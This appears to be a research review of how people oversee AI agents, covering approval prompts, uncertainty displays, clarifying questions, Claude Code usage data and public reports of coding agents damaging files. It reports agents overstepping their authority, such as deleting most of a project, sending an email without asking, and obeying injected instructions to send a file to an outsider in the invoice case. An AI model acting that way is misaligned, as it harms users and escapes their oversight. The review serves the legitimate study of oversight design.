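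No 2026 experiment seems to have assigned some people to approve a plan and others to approve each action that follows from it, with the same planted errors in both groups. Yan's permission experiment compared approving every action with setting general rules in advance, not with approving a plan for a particular task. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compares ways of making people think harder about a plan, such as asking which assumptions lie behind each step. Its materials would also suit a comparison between approving plans and approving actions. Three of its five plans each contain one planted error, either a missing step or an unsuitable one, and the other two contain none, so researchers can measure how often people accept flawed plans and how often they reject sound ones.

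People may review plans more carefully than single actions. A plan requires only one decision, so it should cause less approval fatigue than dozens of prompts, and in everyday use people reject plans far more often than single actions. Plans may also be easier to follow. In a six-user study during the design of *Plover* (2026), an agent that operates a computer's interface, one participant trusted the plan panel but found the list of low-level actions overwhelming.

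Software developers already combine several kinds of checks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who set limits before handing over a task, draft plans with the agent, watch it work and review the result. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats a plan preview and a confirmation before risky steps as separate safeguards, and recommends stricter oversight for higher-impact actions.

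Plan review alone protects the user only if the agent then follows the plan. *From Plan to Action* (2026) gave coding agents explicit plans and measured how closely they followed them. When the plan put fixing a bug before reproducing it, the model Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. The original plan also influenced agents less as their record of work grew longer. Periodically reminding them of the plan improved compliance for DeepSeek-V3 but made little difference for the other models.

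In the invoice case, the agent's plan might have been to reconcile the invoices, calculate the totals and send them to the auditor. A careful user would have been right to approve it. The agent read the attacker's instructions only after it had started work, so the user could have stopped it only if there had been a second check just before the agent sent the file.

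## Experiments on showing an agent's uncertainty

Even when an agent pauses at a good moment, the user still has to decide how closely to look, and an uncertainty display is meant to guide that decision. Researchers have tested several forms:

- a percentage, or a bar that stands for one
- hedged wording, such as "I'm not sure, but..."
- highlighted words or steps where the system is less certain
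- a factuality mark, which is a label or icon beside an answer that indicates high or low confidence or points to sources
- a clarifying question, which reveals what the system doesn't know about the user's wishes

Most of the experiments test these displays on answers to questions, not on actions that an agent is about to take.

### Accurate but useless confidence

Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time and shows "80%" beside every action. The number is accurate, but the user can't use it to choose which actions to check. If the user checks a random third of them, and every check finds and fixes any mistake, the error rate will fall from 20% to about 13.3%.

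Now suppose the agent shows 95% for two thirds of its actions and 50% for the rest, and both figures are accurate. It is still right 80% of the time, because $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 95 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 50 = 80$. The actions marked 50% account for $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 50 \approx 16.7$ of the 20 percentage points of error. A user who checks only those actions removes about 17 points with the same effort.

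Both displays are well calibrated, but only the second has any resolution. Its AUC is 0.81, against 0.5 for the constant figure.

The user must also be able to decide the doubtful cases better than the agent. If they get half of the marked third wrong themselves, replacing the agent's decisions with their own gains nothing on average. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy seem to have run into this problem in a 2020 experiment with confidence scores. According to Poelitz and colleagues, participants accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones but didn't make better decisions, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence.

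### How accurate the displayed confidence is

In the two-level example, the 50% mark falls on 83% of the wrong actions and 21% of the right ones. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle task, the models' uncertainty was much worse at separating wrong placements from correct ones. The researchers considered a simple rule that adds a hedge whenever a model's uncertainty is above its median. For GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, this rule would have hedged 57–68% of wrong placements and 41–48% of correct ones.

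Correcting a model's overconfidence doesn't necessarily fix this. The researchers used temperature scaling, a single adjustment, to lower GPT-4.1's probabilities until their average matched its actual accuracy of 53%. This removed most of the calibration error but didn't improve the AUC, which was 0.64 before and 0.62 after. Like the constant "80%", the scaled figures were about right on average but of little help with any particular move.

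Even the estimates that the model gave when asked separately had a Brier score of 0.253, about the same as always displaying "50%".

The models' uncertainty also reflected some kinds of error better than others. When the researchers made instructions vaguer, the error rate rose from 0% to 77% and the models' uncertainty rose with it. When they instead added pieces that looked like the right one, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but uncertainty barely changed. The models often switched their preference to a look-alike and were almost as confident in it as they had been in the correct piece.

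An office agent might make the same mistake with two similarly named files and attach the wrong one without showing doubt. The invoice case could be harder still, because an agent that has mistaken an attacker's instructions for legitimate ones may have no reason to be uncertain about sending report.csv. Displaying its confidence would then probably reassure the user.

### Hedges on an agent's moves

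Poelitz and colleagues also tested whether hedges help people catch wrong moves. They showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place and the AI reported that it had done so. Participants took the part of the person giving instructions and said, for each move, whether they would accept it, undo it, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction. The AI had chosen the right piece about 36% of the time.

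The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions. The first showed the AI's original message, which often just repeated the instruction. The second added a precise description of the piece. The third and fourth also added hedges to that description. In one, the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to put hedges on about half of the wrong moves and on no correct ones. In the other, the model's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went. The fifth showed the original message together with the AI's board.

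| Version | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Precise description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Description, hedges on known errors | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Description, hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Original message and visible board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 0.90 | −0.07 |

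(The last two columns apply the earlier formulas to average acceptance rates, so they are approximate.)

With the original message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The precise description contained no information about uncertainty, but it reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points without changing acceptance of right ones. It let people compare what the AI had done with what they had asked for, which is also the idea behind the Cumulative Consent Ledger.

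Hedges on known errors reduced acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points, though this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Acceptance of right moves fell by about 5 points, which could be due to chance. So people relied less on the AI mainly where it was wrong, and they did about as well as those who could see the board.

The model's own hedges made people just as cautious as the well-placed ones ($c$ was 0.13 and 0.14), but much worse at telling right moves from wrong ones ($d'$ was 0.25 and 0.98). Compared with the description alone, the model's own hedges lowered acceptance by about 18 points for right moves and only 7 for wrong ones. When the model hedged on a correct move, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. People accepted 62% of the errors that had no hedge, compared with 56% of the same errors when no moves had hedges. The difference is small, but it is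 a reason to worry that people take a missing hedge to mean the move is right.

Poelitz and colleagues conclude that a poorly targeted hedge can do more harm than good. This seems plausible, but none of the differences between the model's own hedges and the description alone were statistically significant. The study also used only early moves, where the model's hedges were close to random (AUC 0.50, compared with 0.65 across all moves in the task). Hedges with an AUC of 0.65 might have helped somewhat.

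### Why studies of hedging disagree

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied how hedged wording affects reliance on language models. They warned that hedging might even increase overreliance if it makes a system seem more trustworthy than it is.

Later papers describe their results differently. Poelitz and colleagues write that hedging lowered users' confidence and acceptance without improving accuracy. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance when the model was wrong, and the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. These accounts are hard to reconcile because, on a yes-or-no question, people who accept fewer wrong answers become more accurate unless they also reject more right ones.

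Small differences in wording could therefore explain some of the disagreement between studies, and so could context. *Rel-A.I* (2024) measured how much people relied on phrases such as "I think it's" and "Undoubtedly it's". Reliance also changed with earlier exchanges with the system, human-like cues and the subject of the question. A hedge that worked in one experiment may have a different effect in another product. Even a well-calibrated estimate can fail if the wording conveys it badly; Poelitz and colleagues cite *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) for this point.

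The task probably matters at least as much. In the puzzle study, participants knew which piece they had asked for, so a hedge could lead them to reread the description and spot a mismatch. Most readers of a medical answer have nothing to compare it with, so a hedge may only make them hesitate unless they can check the answer elsewhere. At a confirmation gate, how easily the user can act on a hedge depends on the error. A user who sees a hedge next to the wrong recipient can correct it immediately, but a hedge next to report.csv helps only if they can open the file and understand its contents.

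### Uncertainty about an answer, a step or a word

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether a more detailed display helps. Their 192 participants, mostly university graduates without medical jobs, each answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone saw the same answers from a language model, half of which were wrong, and could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty display, and each of the others saw one of the three described earlier: the bar, the step diagram or the words shaded red.

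| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 47.2% | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Bar for the whole answer | 76.8% | 56.3% | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Diagram of steps | 81.6% | 50.6% | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Shaded words | 88.1% | 58.3% | 0.97 | 0.69 |

None of the displays reduced reliance on wrong answers. Shaded words significantly increased agreement with the model, from 67% to 73% overall, and the effect did not differ detectably between right and wrong answers. $d'$ was almost the same as without a display, while $c$ rose, so people became more willing to accept answers without getting better at spotting errors. This is surprising because the display marks doubt in red. The researchers suggest that word-level marks offer local reassurance, which may mean that a few red words make the rest of the answer look safe.

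The group shown the bar agreed with wrong answers more often and right answers less often than the other groups, but these differences could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

People who saw the step diagram searched the web for 25% of the answers, compared with 34% in the group without a display, and also followed fewer links. The researchers see a risk that people treat such a diagram as a substitute for outside checking. However, people with the diagram searched for 34% of the wrong answers and only 16% of the right ones, while the search rate in the group without a display did not differ significantly between the two. Most of the searches that people with the diagram skipped may therefore have been unnecessary. They were still no more accurate, which suggests that finding the right answer was difficult even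 for those who searched.

One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident in their answers, but got only half of them right.

The displayed uncertainty may also have contained too little information to help. The researchers balanced the eight questions by whether the model's answer was right and how uncertain the model appeared. If high and low uncertainty were equally common among right and wrong answers, showing it could not have improved people's judgement. The researchers deliberately left the model's confidence uncorrected to reflect what current systems would show.

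The displays also differed in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, not just in their level of detail. For the bar and the diagram, the model estimated its own confidence. The shading was based on the probability of each word as the model wrote it, which can be low simply because another word would have fitted just as well. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of detail from the effects of how the researchers calculated and drew the uncertainty.

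Other ways of choosing what to highlight may work better than word probability. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) mentions a study in which programmers finished faster when the system highlighted the code they were likely to need to edit. Those highlights show the user where to act, which a word's probability doesn't. The paper also mentions a study in which highlighting uncertain parts of an output reduced overreliance but led users to reject more correct answers.

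### Factuality marks in chatbots

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who use AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers contained serious errors, such as a starting dose of a blood pressure drug five times too high. Depending on their group, participants saw a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons alone, source icons with confident or hedged wording, or no mark.

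People rated an answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average when they saw a high-confidence mark and 3.62 when they saw a low-confidence mark. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the confidence mark changed ratings as much as whether the answer was right. The researchers found no sign that the mark's effect differed between right and wrong answers.

The researchers assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right, so the marks could not have helped anyone find errors. The experiment shows that people follow such marks to some extent even when the marks mean nothing. The effect was small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, and the study measured only ratings. Participants did not have to act on the answers and could not check them.

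After giving their ratings, participants learned whether the chatbot had been right. Their trust then depended overwhelmingly on that, and the type of mark no longer made a detectable difference. But trust fell especially sharply when a wrong answer had carried a confident mark. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that designers lean towards showing too little confidence. This may protect the chatbot's reputation, but in the puzzle study, needless hedges led people to reject correct work.

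A confidence percentage can mislead even when it is accurate, because people disagree about what it means. In interviews with eight AI users, aged 16 to 29, some took it as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked its answer. Someone who reads "85%" that way has little reason to check the answer. On an approval prompt, the number would be even more ambiguous, since it could also refer to whether the action will work or whether the user wants it.

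### Whether uncertainty prompts people to check

An uncertainty display that gets people to check an agent's output can be useful even if it doesn't change what they believe. In *Keeping Agents Honest*, Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) argue that cues such as "I'm not sure..." motivate users to check. They report positive effects on user experience from an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. People who verified an output by reading the agent's explanation reported lower trust and reliance than those who checked the information sources, but found the process more seamless.

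These results cover overall trust and reliance, so people may have relied less on the agent even when its output was correct. The comparison between explanations and sources is also hard to interpret if people chose how to verify, because those who already doubted the agent might have preferred one method.

In everyday conversations, hedges seem to make only a small difference to whether people visibly check an answer. Biswas and Lin used their collection of user replies to chatbots to compare what people did after answers with and without uncertain wording. The ratio of checking (asking for evidence or confirmation) to accepting was 1.10 times as high after hedged answers as after unhedged ones, and the ratio of disputing to accepting was 1.04 times as high. In conversations about technical help, the checking ratio was also slightly higher after hedged answers (1.08 times), but the disputing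 ratio was lower (0.86 times).

Because this is observational data, hedges may be more common on questions where people would have asked for more anyway. The records also do not show which answers were right or whether people checked them outside the conversation. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 AI users, looking for more information online was one of the most common ways of checking an answer, and asking the chatbot about its confidence was one of the least common.

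### Clarifying questions

An agent is sometimes uncertain about what the user wants. A percentage shows this poorly because it doesn't tell the user what information is missing. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large Language Model Agents* (2025) argues more generally that one or two overall numbers are too limited for agents that interact with a user, and proposes studying the uncertainty that comes from underspecified requests. An agent can often resolve this uncertainty by asking a question.

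Models don't ask for clarification very often. When Poelitz and colleagues reran the puzzle task with three models, GPT-4.1 asked in 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 in 6.2% and GPT-5 in 16.7%. GPT-5 asked more often in turns where the original agent had picked the wrong piece (22.3%) than in turns where it had picked the right one (11.1%). When the researchers described the board in text instead of showing an image, GPT-5 asked more often overall, but its questions were no longer reliably concentrated in the turns with errors.

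Asking more questions should give the agent better information, but it can also make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing an apartment or arranging a group dinner, with three firm requirements per decision. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and then followed their answers. One of the three recommendations met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one.

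| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 s | 55 s |

Participants relied more on both right and wrong recommendations after answering questions. The questions mostly made them more willing to accept recommendations ($c$ rose from 0 to 0.38), and not much better at telling right ones from wrong ones ($d'$ was 0.56 without questions and 0.66 with them). Some of the added reliance was justified, because the recommendations after the questions better suited the tastes of participants, who asked for fewer changes based on preference (11% of cases instead of 19%). But a better fit doesn't justify accepting more faulty recommendations. Participants who had answered questions also felt less need to double-check, though their general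 trust in the assistant was not significantly different.

The effect was strongest in the parts of the decision that the questions had covered. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves, then recommended a self-installed lock that would take two weeks to arrive. People accepted 60% of recommendations when the error was in a part they had answered a question about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. They also described the error less often in the first case when asked what they would change (23% against 37%).

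Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question may make that part of the task feel settled, or people may read less carefully once they see that the recommendation matches their choice. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because the assistant always used the answers it received.

The same thing could easily happen at a confirmation gate. In the invoice case, the agent might ask whether the auditor wants a spreadsheet or a PDF. If the user chooses a spreadsheet, the agent then asks them to approve sending one. Because the spreadsheet matches their answer, they may be less likely to notice that it contains raw invoice rows. Restating the original restriction in the approval prompt might help, but people in the experiment still missed the errors even though the requirements stayed on screen throughout.

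### Actions that cannot be undone

Of these experiments, the puzzle study comes closest to testing an uncertainty display in an approval prompt, because people judged an agent's action and could reject it. But the agent had already placed the piece, the mistake was harmless, and participants' choices had no effect on the recorded game. Researchers would need to vary the gate and the display in the same experiment, using actions with real consequences, to find out whether a display improves decisions at a real gate.

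The results are likely to differ for agents, because someone who reads a chatbot's answer can accept it for now and check it later, while someone who approves a bank transfer may not get another chance. This changes how useful a high-confidence mark is. In the two-level example, about 3.3 of every 100 actions are wrong but carry a 95% mark. A user who checks only the third of actions with the lower mark will approve all of these errors.

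Checking an action marked 95% finds an error one time in 20. If checks are reliable, a check is worth making when the error would be worse than the effort of 20 checks. For an action marked 50%, the error only has to be worse than the effort of two. At 33 seconds per check, roughly the median decision time with the ledger, those thresholds are about 11 minutes and one minute of lost time. So a user could sensibly skip checking actions marked 95% when an agent is editing a draft, where most mistakes take a few minutes to fix. But they should check every payment or email to an outsider that would do lasting damage if wrong, whatever its mark.

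It is less clear how people would behave. They may read irreversible requests carefully anyway, in which case an uncertainty display would add little. Or they may refuse every irreversible request that carries a hedge, which would stop a lot of legitimate work if the hedges are as poorly targeted as the puzzle model's were.

People may also learn over time how much to rely on a display. *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* (2026) argues that researchers should study displayed uncertainty over repeated interactions, because it shapes when users accept and when they verify across those interactions. An earlier experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin, cited by Poelitz and colleagues, found that the accuracy people had observed affected their acceptance more than the system's stated confidence did. The puzzle, medical and clarifying-question studies each took less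 than half an hour, and only the medical study let participants look up the correct answers during the task. Users who see hundreds of hedged requests turn out fine may start to ignore hedges, just as they stop reading prompts that are nearly always safe.

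## Observed use: how people bypass approval prompts

Software companies can also record what people do with approval prompts in their ordinary work, where the files, deadlines and consequences are real. These records can show how often people refuse requests and how often they arrange not to be asked. Unlike an experiment with planted actions, they don't show which requests were unsafe, so they can't be used to calculate an unsafe approval rate or a $d'$.

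People can bypass a confirmation gate by approving prompts without reading them, or by granting a blanket permission, which lets the agent take a whole class of actions without asking again. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products it examined in April 2026. Anthropic has published detailed figures for one of these products, its coding agent Claude Code.

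### Approvals and refusals in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's August article puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted either figure, or whether the two cover similar users. People may have become less careful, the agent may have made fewer bad requests, or the mix of users may have changed. For example, users who often refused requests may have switched to auto mode, which uses an automated classifier.

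Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast with the 3% as a sign that people look harder at plans. The rejections do count against the idea that users accept any dialog they see. But a plan contains many decisions, and a user may reject it because of just one. If users objected to 3% of decisions wherever they met them, they would reject a plan with 16 independent decisions about 39% of the time, because $1 - 0.97^{16} \approx 0.39$. Users may also routinely reject plans to ask for changes before work starts. So the gap could be large even if people read both kinds of request equally carefully.

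### Permissions that stop the prompts

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt. (Shell commands are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer, from listing files to deleting them.) This share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly as much freedom. These may be percentages of all active users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, or only of the people who wrote rules, in which case about half did.

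Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode, which turns off permission prompts, or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. Bypass mode was on from the start in 25% of interactive sessions.

The 62% includes anyone who chose "don't ask again" even once, perhaps for a harmless command. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. Some of those sessions may have run on isolated machines with nothing valuable to damage, where turning off the prompts is sensible. None of the figures measures attention, since people can watch every step in bypass mode or answer every prompt without reading any.

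The 97% approval rate covers only the requests that users still see. A user who grants a blanket permission approves requests that the agent hasn't made yet, so even a careful decision can turn out badly. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* also points out that agent products have no principled way to narrow these permissions later.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier study of usage data, supports a more favourable interpretation. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic suggests that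 experienced users still oversee the agent, but now do so by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but the increase in interruptions is weak evidence that people would stop a dangerous action. Someone who answers every prompt can stop the agent by refusing, so people who turn the prompts off would have to interrupt more to have the same control. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These reasons suggest that people were watching whether the work was going well, which is different from checking whether each command was safe. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

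All of these figures come from the company that sells the agent, and outsiders can't check them.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's finding that serious harm was more common under manual approval than in auto mode comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The company used only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a company's live database, for example, scored 7 for severity.

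Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested, but it gives no counts, so readers can't work out how uncertain the percentages are.

The comparison covers only flagged sessions, and this alone could produce the gap. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, including 24 with serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 24 in each mode. If the systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions in total, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions would involve serious harm, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

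Users also chose their own mode, possibly according to risk. In March, Anthropic had warned that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed this advice would have done their most dangerous work under manual approval, making manual approval look worse than it is. But people may also have used auto mode for longer tasks, with more chances for something to go wrong, which would bias the comparison against auto mode.

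It is also unclear how much of the harm in manual sessions came from actions that users were asked to approve. Auto mode sets aside users' broadest allow rules, but those rules stay active under manual approval, so an agent in a manual session could have done serious damage without showing a prompt. Unless Anthropic excluded such cases, the comparison may partly reflect the danger of broad allow rules rather than careless approval.

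Using a model as the grader could favour auto mode. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had allowed, it found that the classifier had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A grader that made the same mistake would count some of the harm in auto mode sessions as requested by the user.

A change of default could allow a fairer test, because many users would switch modes as a result of the new default rather than the work they were doing. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August but at first left it optional for enterprise customers. Researchers could compare how the rate of harm across all sessions changed in the two groups.

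### Public reports of damaged files

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) came from GitHub, where users report software problems, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. They excluded cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing harm.

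The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its labels. A report could have several causes. The model's behaviour was a cause in 168 reports, and failures in the software around it were a cause in 218.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 reports (36%). In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. These add up to 111, so about six reports involved both problems. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had a reason to allow deletion for one job, but the permission stayed in effect afterward. One of the uninformative prompts was a request to run a setup script, which looked routine but did not show what the script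 would do.

These reports show how blanket permissions can lead to harm, but not how often. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about an uneventful session, and nobody knows how many sessions ran without prompts and without trouble. Automatic approval was involved in 28% of the reports, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that began in bypass mode, but this doesn't show that bypassing adds little risk. Only 97 of the reports concerned Claude Code, the two percentages cover different periods, and some people may not have mentioned their settings.

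Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive, uninformative prompts lead users to allow everything. The reports are consistent with this, but a report of lost files is much stronger evidence of what the agent did than of why the user had turned the prompts off weeks earlier.

### What practitioners say they do

Two surveys asked people more directly. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then used the answers to write a survey. They recruited 115 unpaid respondents through professional contacts and online communities, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

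Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and 22.4% refused blanket permissions and preferred to decide each time. People may well overstate how careful they are. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, most people approved a clearly dangerous command.

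*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. After screening for duplicates, careless answers and suspected bots, 203 of 583 submissions remained. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

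Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely than the others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% and 67%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70% and 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. So ignorance of the risks is probably not the main reason people approve actions without close review.

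Wu and colleagues treat approval without close review as a habit, not necessarily a mistake, because it can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions. Their survey didn't ask about rules that approve some actions in advance.

### Fatigue, low risk or work pressure

People in these studies gave at least three kinds of reason for not reading prompts, one of which was fatigue. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* reads each request before deciding and called this "exhausting", and another said there were too many to go through.

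Others judged the risk to be low. Several interviewees paid less attention when the agent worked in a controlled environment, and 76.6% of survey respondents said they checked more carefully when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges. This can be a sensible use of limited attention. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions by agents built on its models were irreversible. A user who read only those requests and approved the rest would have a very high approval rate but could still stop the worst mistakes. The estimate comes from a model's classifications, though, and irreversible actions are probably more common among those that trigger a prompt.

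A third reason was pressure to finish work. An interviewee with three hours to deliver something said, "I'm not going to read anything." In Wu and colleagues' survey, half the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who agreed more strongly tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others, though the correlation was weak (0.21).

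The same person can have several reasons for bypassing prompts. The interviewee who found the requests too numerous also relied on a controlled environment and had stopped caring about prompts after seeing many similar ones. This indifference could reflect fatigue or a reasonable lesson from experience.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of another permission system, included a screening question about how often people choose "Always Allow" simply to stop the prompt from appearing. This helps distinguish wanting fewer interruptions from judging that an action is safe. It doesn't distinguish fatigue from hurry, since either could lead someone to answer "often".

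Experiments could separate the motives better by changing one condition at a time. If only one motive were at work, the results should look roughly like this:

| Change | Fatigue | Judgement that risk is low | Work pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long break | Reads more | No change | No change |
| Actions that are harder to undo | Little change | Reads more | Little change |
| A later deadline | Little change | No change | Reads more |

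Simply increasing the number of harmless prompts would not separate fatigue from judgement, because the extra prompts both tire people and give them evidence that the agent is safe. They could also add to time pressure, since they take time to answer.

Companies could also use records of when people grant blanket permissions to help distinguish fatigue from a judgement that the risk is low. Fatigue would be more likely if people usually granted them after a burst of prompts, and a judgement of low risk if they mostly granted them on isolated machines or for actions they could undo. A rule that someone writes for one task and then removes also looks more deliberate than one they leave in place for months.

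Other people may skip prompts because they prefer to watch the agent and interrupt it. Wu and colleagues propose testing whether these people read approval requests less closely. If so, researchers would also need to measure whether they interrupt in time. A developer can usually undo a bad edit a minute later, but a user can't take back report.csv after an agent mistakenly sends it to the auditor.

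## Studies of what people are willing to delegate

Usage logs cover only the tasks that people gave to an agent. Someone who finds approval prompts tiresome, or worries about what the agent might send, can do the task by hand, which leaves no refusal in the logs. A confirmation gate could therefore change how much work people delegate, as well as which requests they approve.

### Measures of delegation

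Delegation is a behaviour, and an experiment can record it in three ways:

- **Handover:** the share of tasks that people give to the agent when they could do them themselves.
- **Autonomy granted:** which actions they let the agent take without asking, as in the rules that participants set in Yan's permission experiment.
- **Withdrawal:** whether they take a task back after handing it over, or do the next one themselves.

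A high figure isn't good in itself, because handing over more work only helps if the agent does it well.

Many studies instead ask people how willing they would be to delegate, and the answers depend heavily on which part of a task the question covers. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a paper on shopping agents, cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 scenarios. It distinguished how much of the task the AI should carry out, how closely people wanted to work with it, how far it should lead, and where authority should remain. In their own words, participants tended to want an AI that does much of the work while they keep oversight, approval or the final decision. This is close to asking for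 confirmation gates, although participants were only imagining the prompts.

### An email sent without asking

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science undergraduates do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The tasks used made-up documents and a test email account. After each task, participants rated the agent on seven five-point scales and wrote down what had been most confusing or risky.

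| Task | Privacy risk | Stakes | Reversible | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Low | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
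| Check an assignment before submission | Moderate | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Participants trusted the agent least with the email, and their wish to be asked first was by far the strongest there. The submission check had the highest stakes, but its ratings were close to those of the low-stakes tasks. The researchers classed it as irreversible because a student could submit the wrong file. But the agent only identified the file, so participants could check its answer before doing anything. In the email task, the agent itself took an action that reached another person and could not be undone. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone do not make people want a confirmation gate.

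They call the reaction to the email "delegation regret", meaning dissatisfaction that an agent acted beyond what the user would have authorised, even when the result was good. All 20 participants wrote that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. The reaction was milder in the schedule task, where eight people were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

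### What the regret might reflect

The email was less clearly unauthorised than this definition suggests, because the task was to draft and send it. One participant admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought there should have been a "guardrail". For this person, regret meant wanting a last look before an action they had requested. If that is common, many people still want a gate after clearly telling an agent to send something.

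Some of the drop in trust could also reflect the quality of the email. Most participants thought its content was adequate or good, but they rated this task the least successful of the five. The written question was also specifically about anything confusing or risky, which would draw complaints even from people who were mostly content.

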